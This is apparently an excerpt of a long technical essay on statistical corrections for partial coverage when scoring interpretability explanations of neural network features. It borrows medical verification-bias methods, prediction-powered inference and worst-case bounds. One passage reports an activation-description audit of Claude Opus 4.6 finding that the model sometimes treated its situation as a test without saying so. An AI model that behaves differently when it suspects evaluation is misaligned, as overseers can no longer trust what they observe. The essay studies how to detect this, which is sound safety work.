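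### What the corrections did to medical results

Corrections can greatly change a test's apparent accuracy. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) studies a breast cancer test that examines cells drawn out with a thin needle. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) reanalyses older data on a liver scan and on diaphanography, which shines light through the breast to look for tumours. Alonzo gives figures for stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for heart disease.

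| Test | Cases checked | Uncorrected sensitivity | Begg and Greenes | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast needle test | 943 of 1,613 | 97% | 86% | 87% |
| Liver scan | 344 of 650 | 90% | 84% | 83% |
| Diaphanography | 88 of 900 | 79% | 29% | 28% |
| Stress echocardiography | 78 of 487 | 74% | 24% | not reported |

The methods agree closely. Inverse probability weighting matched the Begg and Greenes method in the two data sets where Arifin and Yusof tried it. But all the methods assume that the data are missing at random, so their agreement doesn't show that they are correct.

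Follow-up data from the breast study can be used to check Begg and Greenes' assumption. Of 771 tumours with a negative needle test, 139 were also removed and examined under a microscope, and 24 of those (17%) were cancer. Begg and Greenes' method assumes the same rate among the other 632, which adds 109 cancers. But doctors followed 472 of those 632 for about 18 months and found only one cancer. Follow-up can miss slow-growing tumours, but it seems unlikely to have missed the 80 or so others that a 17% rate implies. Doctors had probably ordered the microscope examination for women whose X-rays or symptoms looked worrying, so the true sensitivity may be closer to the uncorrected 97% than to the corrected 86%. The imputation model still gave 87%, even though it included the X-ray findings.

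The heart study probably has the same problem. Only 28 of the 407 patients with a negative ultrasound had the reference standard test, and 15 of those 28 had heart disease. The correction assumes that more than half of the other 379 also had it.

Positivity barely held in Day and colleagues' study of prostate cancer screening. They gave 403 men three tests, and men with any positive result were supposed to have a biopsy. All three tests were negative for 221 men, and only one of them had a biopsy. He had it because software had flagged something on his MRI scan.

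The correction raised MRI's specificity from 51% to 79% and left its sensitivity at 88%. The unchanged sensitivity depends heavily on one man's biopsy, which evidently found no serious cancer, so the method counted the other 220 men as not having it either. If his biopsy had found serious cancer, the method would have counted all 220 as having it, and MRI's sensitivity would have fallen to about 7%. Day and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if some people with negative results are checked, and cite advice to choose them at random.

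Corrections can underestimate sensitivity in small samples even when both conditions hold. Arifin and Yusof simulated studies of 200 people, 10% of whom had the disease, with a test whose true sensitivity was 90%. The average estimate was about 83% with Begg and Greenes' method and between 78% and 80% with imputation. With 1,000 people, the averages were 90% and 89%, respectively.

Much of the shortfall in the small studies seems to come from the simulation itself, because Arifin and Yusof discarded any data set with an empty cell in its table. About 45% of the small data sets would have contained no checked person whose disease the test had missed, so the test would have looked perfect in them. Discarding them would by itself lower the average to about 84%. An interpretability team would make the same error if it drew a new sample whenever the first contained no misses. Discarding data sets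 would not explain why imputation did worse than the other methods, which Arifin and Yusof also found surprising.

### Adding a prediction for every case

Doubly robust estimators combine a model of who has the disease with weights for who was checked. Let ρᵢ be the predicted probability that case i has the disease. Alonzo's formula is equivalent to replacing each true status with

Dᵢ* = ρᵢ + Vᵢ(Dᵢ − ρᵢ)/πᵢ

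and then calculating

sensitivity = Σ TᵢDᵢ* / Σ Dᵢ*

Unchecked cases contribute only their predictions to the estimate. Checked cases also contribute the error in their prediction, weighted to represent similar unchecked cases. If the weights are right, these weighted errors correct for bad predictions on average. If the predictions are right, the errors average zero whatever the weights. The estimate is therefore reliable in large samples if either the model behind the weights or the model behind the predictions is correct. In an audit where researchers choose each case's probability of being checked, the weights are right by design, and the predictions affect only the estimate's precision.

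Machine-learning researchers have developed a close relative called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It combines a few trusted labels with cheap predictions for a large number of cases. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give a common version for estimating an average:

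estimate = (average prediction over all cases) + (average of label minus prediction over labelled cases)

If every case has the same chance of being labelled, this is the average of the doubly robust Dᵢ* above. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) prove that the connection holds in general in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, and extend the method to sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of papers that use the approach to evaluate AI systems, usually by combining a language model's judgements with human ones.

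Suppose a cheap language model labels all 99,500 silent passages in the dog example. It catches 90% of the 600 mentions and wrongly flags 1% of the other passages, for a total of 1,529 flags. A person carefully labels a random 995 of the passages and finds six mentions, while the model flags about 15 of the same passages. The model therefore overcounts by about nine in the sample, or about 900 in the whole set. Subtracting 900 from 1,529 gives 629, close to the true 600.

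However, the predictions have made the estimate less precise. By Song and colleagues' formula for the variance, when only a small share of cases have trusted labels, predictions help only if

Cov(Y, Ŷ) > ½ Var(Ŷ)

where Y is the trusted label and Ŷ is the prediction. Here the covariance is 0.0053 and half the variance is 0.0076. The standard error of the number of missed mentions rises from about 244 with the person's labels alone to about 323. The model's false alarms are rare, but they still outnumber the real mentions.

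*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the predictions less influence when they are poor. In Zou and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the estimate becomes

estimate = labelled estimate + ω × (prediction-based estimate on all cases − prediction-based estimate on labelled cases)

With ω = 0, the predictions have no effect. The best value of ω in this example is about 0.35, which reduces the standard error to about 202.

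The original method also assumes that labels are missing completely at random. That assumption would fail on the full set of 1,495 labelled passages, because the researcher was 100 times as likely to label a passage on which the feature fires as a silent one. The researcher can use weights or, as here, make a separate estimate for the silent passages. Song and colleagues also warn against "double-dipping", or using the same labelled cases to train a model and to correct it. For example, a team that adjusted a labelling prompt until its output agreed with the audit labels would get confidence intervals that were too narrow.

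### Labelling the likely misses more often

A model that takes little compute is more useful for choosing which passages a person should label. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) studies a similar problem in search systems, where a fast program picks candidate documents and may leave out relevant ones. The paper recommends splitting the excluded documents into groups and labelling more documents from the groups most likely to contain relevant ones.

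In the dog example, the model's 1,529 flags form a shortlist that contains 540 of the 600 missed mentions. The other 60 are among the remaining 97,971 silent passages. Suppose a person labels 250 passages from the shortlist and 745 from the rest, the same total of 995 as before. Each labelled passage from the shortlist has a weight of about 6, and each of the others about 132. The standard error of the estimated number of missed mentions falls to about 98, less than half the standard error that the best use of the predictions gave after random sampling.

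The next table shows typical results. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, and those for the shortlist designs combine the extremes of both groups.

| Silent passages labelled | Mentions typically found | Range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 995 at random | 6 | 23–65% |
| 250 from the shortlist, 745 from the rest | 88 and 0 | 27–47% |
| 5,250 at random | 32 | 32–49% |
| 250 from the shortlist, 5,000 from the rest | 88 and 3 | 34–46% |

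The shortlist mainly rules out high values. The low end of the range barely moves in the second row because finding no mentions in 745 passages is still compatible with almost 500 mentions in the rest. Only more labels from outside the shortlist can rule out that many. Labelling only the shortlist would be a mistake because it would break the positivity condition and miss any mention that the cheap model cannot recognise.

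The weighted sampling that Oikarinen and colleagues used for neurons in image models, mentioned earlier, applies the same idea. They wanted the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether each image shows the concept in its explanation. Having three people label every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. The team instead used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to guess which images show the concept, and sampled image i with probability

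qᵢ ∝ |aᵢ × cᵢ + 0.001|

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and cᵢ is SigLIP's guess, both rescaled to an average of zero. The 0.001 is there to give every image some chance of selection. With two raters for each of 90 images, an explanation cost $0.72 to evaluate, and the team expected the estimated correlation to be off by 12–16% on average. If no cheap guess is available, sampling by activation alone also did much better than uniform sampling.

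### A random audit of one feature

Medical researchers have to rely on the missing-at-random assumption because they don't control who gets checked. Patients refuse biopsies, and doctors order them for reasons they don't record. In an interpretability study, the evaluator can choose the probabilities, run any passage through the model again, and label more passages if the first sample is too small. The evaluator can therefore make both conditions hold. The mathematics of the corrections is the same in both fields.

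An audit of how well a feature detects a concept could go like this:

1. Define the population, for example 100,000 passages drawn at random from the conversations that a safety monitor would read. The result will apply only to text of this kind.
2. Run the model on every passage and record how strongly the feature fires.
3. Write a rule for what counts as an example of the concept, including borderline cases.
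4. Sort the passages into groups, such as strong activations, weak activations, silent passages on a shortlist, and all other silent passages. The shortlist can come from a cheap model, a keyword search or related features.
5. Give each group a labelling probability above zero, and let a random number generator choose the passages.
6. Shuffle the chosen passages and label them all in the same way, without showing the labeller which group they came from.
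7. Weight each label by one over its probability, and report the estimates with their intervals, the raw counts and the probabilities.

The evaluator should set the probabilities before seeing the audit's labels. *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection* (2026) does this, giving every item in a group the same probability. Adjusting the probabilities as labels come in can save effort, but the ordinary formulas for the standard error may then be wrong. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that estimating the best probabilities from the same data makes the observations depend on one another. A simple alternative is to set the probabilities using a small pilot sample and leave that sample out of the final estimate.

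The cost is modest for a single important feature. One rater would label 5,750 passages, 500 on which the feature fires and 5,250 on which it does not. This would cost $23 at the $0.004 per rating that Oikarinen and colleagues paid for images, though passages of text would take longer to judge.

The same design can test an explanation instead of a feature. The recorded activation is then the ground truth, and the scorer's predictions take the most resources to collect. The evaluator would sample passages by activation strength and by how closely they match the explanation, then weight the scorer's results.

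Reweighting old scores is less promising. If OpenAI's team drew both the five strongest and the five random passages in its top-and-random test from the same 50,000, each random passage would stand for about 10,000 passages, while each of the strongest would count once. The corrected score would then depend almost entirely on the five random passages. Many published evaluations also don't report how likely each passage was to be chosen, so readers cannot work out the weights.

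An audit of passages also cannot help with components that have no explanation to score, which require a different kind of correction.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these corrections assume that the labels are correct. They fix the bias from choosing which cases to label, but not errors in the labels themselves, and weighting can magnify the effect of those errors. In the first dog example, each labelled silent passage stands for 100. If one of the 995 were wrongly labelled as a mention, it would add 100 missed mentions that don't exist, and the estimated sensitivity would fall from 40% to 36%.

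The corrections do not help if the scorer wrongly labels 1% of the passages without dogs as mentions. As shown earlier, this error halves the feature's apparent sensitivity to about 20%. The sample would contain about ten false mentions as well as the six real ones, and labelling more passages with the same scorer would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns of a related mistake, where researchers collect too few trusted labels because they plan a study as if predictions were just as good.

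*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* points out that false mentions among the excluded items can only raise the estimated number of misses. They make a claim such as "the feature misses at most 1,500 mentions" too cautious rather than unsafe. Labels that overlook real mentions are more dangerous because they can make the upper limit too low. If the evaluator knows that the labeller recognises at least 80% of real mentions, dividing the limit by 0.8 corrects for those it overlooks. A claim about sensitivity needs more than this correction, because false mentions among the passages on which the feature fires would inflate the number it appears to catch.

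The easiest correction is often to recheck some of the labels. In the example with the faulty scorer, a person would need to reread only 16 silent passages to remove the ten false mentions. To find any real mentions that the scorer missed, the person would need to check a random sample of the passages it rejected. Prediction-powered inference can then combine the scorer's labels with the person's.

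Another option is to collect several ratings and allow for the raters' error rate. Oikarinen and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. They estimate an error rate of 13% and assume that 1% of images show the concept, so an image that one rater accepts has only a 6% chance of showing it. Two acceptances raise the chance to 31%, and three to 75%. The calculation assumes that raters' mistakes are independent, which is more plausible for different people than for repeated runs of one language model.

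The team reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings when they replaced the 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image. But SigLIP's mistakes can then affect the labels as well as the choice of images, and weighting corrects only for the choice. Using SigLIP's estimates raised the average score of all five explanation methods on both image models tested, by more than half in some cases. The highest-scoring method was the same either way.

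## Corrections when the unscored part may differ in unknown ways

A random audit works because the evaluator chooses which passages to label. If a team leaves out the features that are hard to explain, whether a feature enters the average depends on how accurately it can be explained, and reweighting the remaining features cannot correct the resulting bias. The team can report a range instead of a single figure, or study some of the features it left out.

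### Why weighting fails

Nonignorable missing data is also called "missing not at random", because the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (2024) describes a long-term trial that measured patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Patients in poor condition may drop out before the final measurement, so the missing counts are probably lower than the recorded ones.

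Features that resist explanation cause the same problem. Let q be the accuracy of a component's explanation, V be 1 if the component enters the score, and X be whatever the team recorded about it, such as how often it fires. Weighting requires

E[q | X, V = 0] = E[q | X, V = 1]

This means unscored features must be as easy to explain, on average, as scored features with the same records. That is very unlikely if they went unscored because they were hard to explain.

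In this invented example, the method covers 70% of 10,000 features:

| | Features | Scored | Average accuracy of the scored ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 |
| Rare | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.76 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.85 |

Weighting the two groups equally lowers the average from 0.85 to 0.83. If the 3,000 unscored features have an average accuracy of 0.55, the true average across all features is 0.76. Weighting corrects for the shortage of rare features among those scored, but it still relies on the unscored rare features being as easy to explain as the scored ones.

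If a team drops every feature that scores below a cut-off, weighting is impossible because those features had no chance of entering the average.

In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), Manski calls the missing-at-random assumption "non-refutable". Alonzo does describe models for testing whether disease status influenced which patients doctors checked, but these models need several tests or other recorded details, and their results depend on the equations the statistician assumes. For missing index test results, Stahlmann and colleagues found only a few methods that handle data missing not at random.

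### Worst-case bounds

A team can also assume nothing at all about the unscored components. In the coverage formula, A = cQ₁ + (1 − c)Q₀, only Q₀ is unknown. If scores run from 0 to 1, Q₀ must lie somewhere between those limits, so

cQ₁ ≤ A ≤ cQ₁ + (1 − c)

If coverage is 0.7 and accuracy on the covered components is 0.85, accuracy over all components is between 0.595 and 0.895. The width of this range is the share of components without a score, here 0.3. If the score is a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, the range is twice as wide.

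Economists call this partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes it from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Testing the covered features on more passages would make the 0.85 more precise, but the range would still be 0.3 wide.

Published coverage is often much lower than 70%. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts, so if a proportion were measured only on those prompts, its possible values over all the prompts they tried would span a range about 0.75 wide. In the *ScopeSAE* comparison, 32% of the new design's features passed the filter, with a mean rating of 4.44 out of 5. The mean over all its features could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.8. For TopK, with 18% coverage and a mean of 4.15, the range is 1.6 to 4.8. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell from these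 ratings which design has the more interpretable features.

Ranges this wide have put researchers off. According to Manski, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran thought the results too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range is an honest statement of what the data show. Researchers can narrow it with assumptions, but the conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions get stronger, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. For the example above:

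| Assumption about the unscored 30% | Accuracy over all components |
|---|---|
| None | 0.595–0.895 |
| No better than the scored part | 0.595–0.85 |
| No worse than chance (0.5) | 0.745–0.895 |
| Both of these | 0.745–0.85 |
| Same as the scored part | 0.85 |

The assumption of at least chance accuracy is fairly safe when the metric is balanced accuracy. An actively misleading explanation can score below 0.5, but the average score is unlikely to be that low.

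*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) shows how much a weak assumption can narrow the range of possible values. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so with no assumption about the untested people, the range for the infection rate was more than 99 percentage points wide. Because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, it was reasonable to assume that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested ones. With that assumption, and a limit on how many negative results were wrong, the range was 0.1% to 51.7%.

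The matching assumption for features is that unscored ones are no easier to explain than scored ones. This is reasonable for features that a team dropped because it found no good explanation, but doubtful for features that fired too rarely to test, since Smith and colleagues found that frequent features tended to score worse.

Combining several incomplete studies can also narrow the range. Manski gives an example of three doctors whose records put the survival rate of their patients at 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. An interpretability team could divide its features at random between two text collections and combine the resulting ranges, but only if average accuracy is the same on both.

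### How large a gap would change the conclusion

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers vary an unknown quantity and report when the conclusion changes. For an average score, the natural quantity to vary is the gap between the scored and unscored parts, g = Q₁ − Q₀. The coverage formula then becomes

A = Q₁ − (1 − c)g

A claim that accuracy is at least A* holds only if

g ≤ (Q₁ − A*) / (1 − c)

A team with the same coverage and score can claim an accuracy of at least 0.80 over all features only if the gap is at most 0.05/0.3, or about 0.167.

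| Gap | Accuracy on the unscored part | Accuracy over all features | Is the claim of 0.80 true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 0.167 | 0.683 | 0.80 | Just |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.76 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.745 | No |

Whether a gap of 0.167 is plausible depends on why the features have no score. A gap that large seems unlikely if they are unscored only because they are rare, since Paulo and colleagues' median detection score hardly changed when more rare features became testable. It is quite likely if they are unscored because they lack a convincing explanation. A weaker claim of at least 0.70 would hold even if the unscored features were at chance.

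When two methods are compared, each has its own gap between its accuracy on the features it scored and on those it didn't. In the invented example from earlier, the selective method scored 0.90 on half the features, and the broad method scored 0.82 on 90% of them. The selective method is better over all features only if its gap is less than 0.16 plus a fifth of the broad method's gap.

Some people may find it easier to judge how strongly accuracy affects selection. Alonzo describes a method that Zhou published in 1993, which requires the ratio between the chances that diseased and healthy patients with the same test result get checked. A simplified version works for explanations that are either right or wrong. If features that the method would explain correctly are λ times as likely to enter the score as the others, then

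A = Q₁ / (Q₁ + λ(1 − Q₁))

If Q₁ is 0.85, the true share of correct explanations falls to 80% when λ is about 1.4 and to 74% when λ is 2, so fairly mild selection is enough to defeat the claim. Alonzo notes that doctors rarely know the ratio, so trying several values is best.

Sensitivity and specificity need a two-dimensional version of this analysis. Kosinski and Barnhart proposed one in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003). They consider every possible number of diseased patients among those whom nobody checked, and plot all the resulting pairs of sensitivity and specificity. They call the area that these pairs cover the "test ignorance region". With the earlier notation, let u₁ and u₀ be the numbers of unchecked positives and negatives, and let d₁ and d₀ be how many of them have the disease. Then

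sensitivity = (s₁ + d₁) / (s₁ + d₁ + s₀ + d₀)

specificity = (r₀ + u₀ − d₀) / (r₀ + u₀ − d₀ + r₁ + u₁ − d₁)

Alonzo applies these formulas to the stress echocardiography study. Sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%, and specificity from 26% to 98%. The uncorrected estimates, a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 65%, each fall within these ranges but cannot both be true. A sensitivity of 74% would require almost all the unchecked negatives to be healthy, which would put specificity above 91%. The analysis can therefore rule out a published result even when it can't provide a more accurate one.

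### Following up a sample of the excluded components

More data on the excluded components would be better than any assumption about them. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed using Neyman's 1938 design to follow a cheap postal survey with interviews of a random sample of the people who had not replied. Because the sample is random, its average is an unbiased estimate for everyone who did not reply, however different they are from those who did. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) suggests that medical researchers can do something similar by telephoning patients or reading their records.

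For features, the estimate is cQ₁ + (1 − c)Q̂₀, where Q̂₀ is the average accuracy in the follow-up sample. If m features are in the sample and their scores have a standard deviation of s, the follow-up adds a standard error of about

(1 − c) × s / √m

Suppose a team scores 50 of the 3,000 excluded features and finds an average of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Accuracy over all features is then about 0.76, plus or minus 0.012. Scoring this sample narrows the range of possible accuracies from a width of 0.3 to about 0.025, not counting any uncertainty in Q₁.

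Some follow-ups will fail. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) applies worst-case bounds only to the cases still missing after the second attempt. In its survey experiment on political polarisation, 536 of 1,980 people did not complete the second survey, so the effect of a news article could have been anywhere from −1.54 to 1.71 on a scale of 0 to 6. The researchers chose 100 of the 536 at random and offered them $4 instead of the original $1. Of these, 72 answered, which narrowed the range to between −0.34 and 0.57. In the invented feature example, if the follow-up worked for only 40 of the 50 features and those averaged 0.55, overall accuracy would be between 0.727 and 0.787, before accounting for sampling error.

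The follow-up must also measure the same thing as the first round, an assumption that Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. This assumption could fail in a survey if people answer differently in person than by post. Such failures are a bigger problem for interpretability, because the obvious way to explain a difficult feature is to use a better method. If a person works out what a feature does after an automated method has failed, that shows the feature has an explanation, but the person's score doesn't measure the automated method's accuracy.

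The team should therefore start by running the original method on the sampled features without the filters and with more text. This measures the missing Q₀ directly. Scoring all 3,000 excluded features would cost about $18 at Paulo and colleagues' price for detection, so for many filters the team doesn't need to sample. Having GPT-4o rate another 100 features per design that failed the filter could have addressed most of the uncertainty in the *ScopeSAE* comparison.

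The team can then use a slower, more thorough method to find out how many of the remaining features can be explained. They should also use it on a random sample of features that already have scores. Otherwise, a difference between the two groups could come from the change of method.

### Does an unexplained component have an accuracy?

A critic could object that this whole approach rests on a mistake:

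1. Accuracy measures how well an explanation predicts what a component does.
2. Some components have no explanation.
3. Those components therefore have no accuracy, which is different from having an unknown one.
4. So nothing is missing from the average, and there is nothing to correct.

Medical statisticians take this kind of argument seriously. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, discuss quality-of-life trials in which some patients die before the end. They write that the outcome for those patients is arguably "undefined, rather than missing". Similarly, a study of how job training affects pay has no wage to record for people who remain unemployed. A patient who drops out of a trial, by contrast, still has a quality of life that the researchers could in principle have measured.

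The critic is right that accuracy belongs to explanations, but most excluded features could still be explained and scored. They are more like patients who drop out of a trial, whose outcomes exist but go unrecorded, than patients who die, for whom the outcome is undefined. A language model will usually write an explanation of a feature if given a few passages on which the feature fires, and a scorer can grade the result. A feature that a team removed for scoring badly already has a score. The components that have no explanation are mainly those that never fired on the text and those for which a method declined to answer.

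Even for those components, whether anything is missing from the average depends on the claim it supports. Nothing is missing if the claim is only about the explanations that the method produced. A claim about how much of the network the method explains must include the other components too, and the share of all components explained correctly is well defined even if some have no explanation. Manski makes a similar criticism of economists who report a precise effect for a narrower group when they cannot estimate the effect that matters for a policy.

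### Counting a missing explanation as a failure

One answer to the critic is to give unexplained components a bad score, as intention-to-diagnose analysis does with unreadable scans, but the result depends on the score chosen. In the running example, counting each unexplained feature as 0 gives an overall accuracy of 0.595, while counting it as 0.5 gives 0.745. Zhao and colleagues note that the value statisticians assign to patients who die can be just as controversial.

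Ranking unexplained features last avoids having to give them a numerical score. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) describes measures that treat death as the worst outcome and use only the order of the results. One of these is the chance that a random patient on the new treatment does better than a random patient on the old one. For features, the simplest equivalent is the median score over all features, with the unexplained ones at the bottom. If 30% are unexplained, about 29% of the explained features score below this median. If more than half are unexplained, the median feature has no explanation.

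A confident but wrong explanation can be worse than none, because it could mislead a safety team, whereas a blank entry would prompt someone to investigate. Scoring blanks as the worst result would also encourage developers to build methods that always guess.

### Reporting coverage and accuracy together

A team can avoid choosing a penalty by reporting accuracy and coverage separately, such as 0.85 accuracy on 70% of features. Similarly, in medicine, Simel and colleagues proposed reporting a test's yield (the share of its results that are clearly positive or negative) alongside its sensitivity and specificity. Stahlmann and colleagues, who describe this proposal, warn that doctors unfamiliar with yield may ignore it.

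Comparing one accuracy figure and one coverage figure for each method does not always show which method is better. A team can usually raise accuracy by dropping more features, so it should report accuracy at several levels of coverage. It can then compare methods at the same level of coverage.

Another possible comparison comes from research on patients who die. Zhao and colleagues separate the time a patient would survive under either treatment from the extra time that only one treatment provides. Researchers can then compare the treatments fairly over the shared period and report the quality of the extra time separately. Similarly, a team could compare two explanation methods on the features that both explain, then report how well each does on the features that only it explains.

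Suppose method A explains 7,000 features and method B explains 5,000, with 4,500 in common:

| Invented results | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 4,500 shared features | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Features that only this method explains | 2,500 | 500 |
| Accuracy on those | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Average over everything it explains | 0.81 | 0.86 |

B leads by 0.05 on the ordinary averages but by only 0.02 on the shared features, and A explains 2,000 more features. Comparing on shared cases is easier for features than for patients, because a team can run both methods on every feature, while a patient usually receives only one treatment and nobody knows how long they would have survived on the other. The comparison does not work for two different autoencoders, because their features do not match one to one.

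### A test that needs no explanation

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids the critic's argument by testing the feature instead of its explanation. The paper counts a feature as interpretable if a person can tell passages where it fires from passages where it doesn't, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

In their main test, called intruder detection, a judge sees five 32-token passages and has to find the intruder, the one on which the feature doesn't fire. The other four come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the test covers all ten tenths. The intruder makes other features fire. The software highlights the tokens on which the feature fires and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. A judge who guessed would be right 20% of the time.

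Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from sparse autoencoders trained on a small open model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

The features that were easy for people were mostly easy for language models too. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, although people usually did better. On 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, but each feature had only three to five trials. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, so its low scores would reflect its own limits as a judge more than differences in the features.

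The human scores also correlated with fuzzing scores (0.77) and detection scores (0.48). This suggests that intruder detection measures something close to what fuzzing measures, without needing an explanation. Some of the agreement may come from the highlighting that both tests use. Chen found that highlighting in fuzzing tests can reveal the answer, and random highlighting could also make an intruder stand out.

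The test does not remove the coverage problem, because a feature needs several firing passages in each tenth of its range and the rarest features have too few. Paulo and Belrose also propose a test that takes less compute, using a small model to measure how similar passages are. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, but only after they had trained the small model on about 300 features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. It may work less well on features that are hard to explain, where a team would most need it.

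Intruder detection also cannot supply the missing Q₀, because it does not grade explanations. It is best used to follow up on excluded features. If a judge can reliably find the intruder for an excluded feature, the feature has a recognisable pattern that the explanation method missed. If the judge does no better than guessing, the feature may have no pattern in its inputs, though it could still have a describable effect on the model's output. Distinguishing these cases requires enough trials per feature. With ten trials, a judge who is guessing would get five or more right about 3% of the time, so a team that used five as its threshold would wrongly find a pattern in about 33 of every 1,000 features without one.

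For most purposes, the best answer to the critic is to report coverage and accuracy together, because this requires no penalty for blanks and hides no failures. Counting blanks as failures suits claims about what a user will find in a catalogue. Intruder detection helps to show why the blanks are there.

### Which corrections carry over

The table covers the corrections from this and earlier sections. The judgements about interpretability are inferences from the medical and statistical work.

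| Correction | What it assumes | Where that can hold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving cases out | The missing cases resemble the rest | Components, inputs or prompts missing at random | Safe after random sampling, risky otherwise |
| Intention to diagnose | An unreadable case is as bad as an error | Components in a catalogue, or prompts a user needs explained | Useful as a pessimistic figure |
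| Third row for inconclusive results | A slower check can serve as the truth | Components that fire often enough to study | Worth reporting when such a check exists |
| Weighting by firing frequency | Frequency reflects importance, and the text is representative | Components, for claims about typical use | Report beside the plain average |
| Begg and Greenes, or inverse probability weighting | Selection depends only on recorded facts, and every kind of case has a chance | Inputs and prompts that the evaluator samples, but not components that resisted explanation | Best choice for a planned audit |
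| Multiple imputation | The same, plus a good model of the missing labels | Inputs and prompts with many recorded details | Little gain in a simple audit |
| Doubly robust estimates and prediction-powered inference | Known sampling probabilities or good predictions, and correct trusted labels | Inputs and prompts with cheap labels | Helpful if the cheap labels are good |
| Latent class models | The labellers make independent errors | Rarely, if the labellers are similar language models | Careful human labels are safer |
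| Separate scores for weak activations and near misses | The share of each kind in ordinary text is known | Inputs, and prompts grouped by template | Recommended |
| Retesting selected components | The new passages are independent and free of the old flaws | Components chosen for their high scores | Recommended |
| Removing clues and adding baselines | The checks cover the shortcuts a scorer could use | Inputs used in scoring tests | Necessary, but cannot fix missing cases |
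| Worst-case bounds | Scores have an upper and lower limit | Components, inputs and prompts | Always valid, but often wide |
| Bounds with a floor or ceiling | Unscored cases do no worse than chance, or no better than scored ones | Components that resisted explanation, less surely rare ones | A good default when follow-up is impossible |
| Sensitivity analysis | Readers can judge how large a gap is plausible | Components, inputs and prompts | Report the gap that would overturn the claim |
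| Follow-up of a random sample | Both rounds measure the same thing | Components that more text can make testable, and prompts where tracing failed | The strongest remedy for outcome-dependent gaps |
| Coverage and accuracy as a pair | The population is clearly defined | Components, inputs and prompts | Always report |
| Intruder detection | The judge is capable, and enough firing passages exist | Components with a pattern in their inputs | Finds missed patterns, but does not grade explanations |

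## Which claims a score on the covered part can support

A study that covers a quarter of a network can be enough for one conclusion and nearly useless for another. Interpretability researchers make three kinds of claim, and gaps in coverage affect each one differently:

- An existence claim is that a network contains a certain mechanism, or used it on a certain prompt.
- An average claim is that a method is right at a certain rate.
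- An absence claim is that a network contains no mechanism of a certain kind.

### Claims that a mechanism exists

Partial coverage does not weaken an existence claim, because nothing in the unexamined part of a network can make a finding in the examined part false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. They used the descriptions to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although its output did not mention this. The team checked these cases with independent methods. If those checks were sound, the finding holds even if the descriptions are useless for most other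 activations.

Confirmed cases also set a minimum for how common a mechanism is, as in the study of planned rhymes described earlier.

False positives are a bigger threat to existence claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many methods besides sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

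Searching through many features carries the same risk. Suppose a team has six harmful and six harmless prompts, and every feature fires on each prompt with a probability of one half, regardless of content. The chance that a given feature fires on exactly the six harmful prompts is 1 in 4,096. Among 100,000 features, about 24 would do so by luck. Higher coverage makes this worse because it adds candidates. The team can reduce the risk by using new prompts to test the features it finds.

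### Claims about an average

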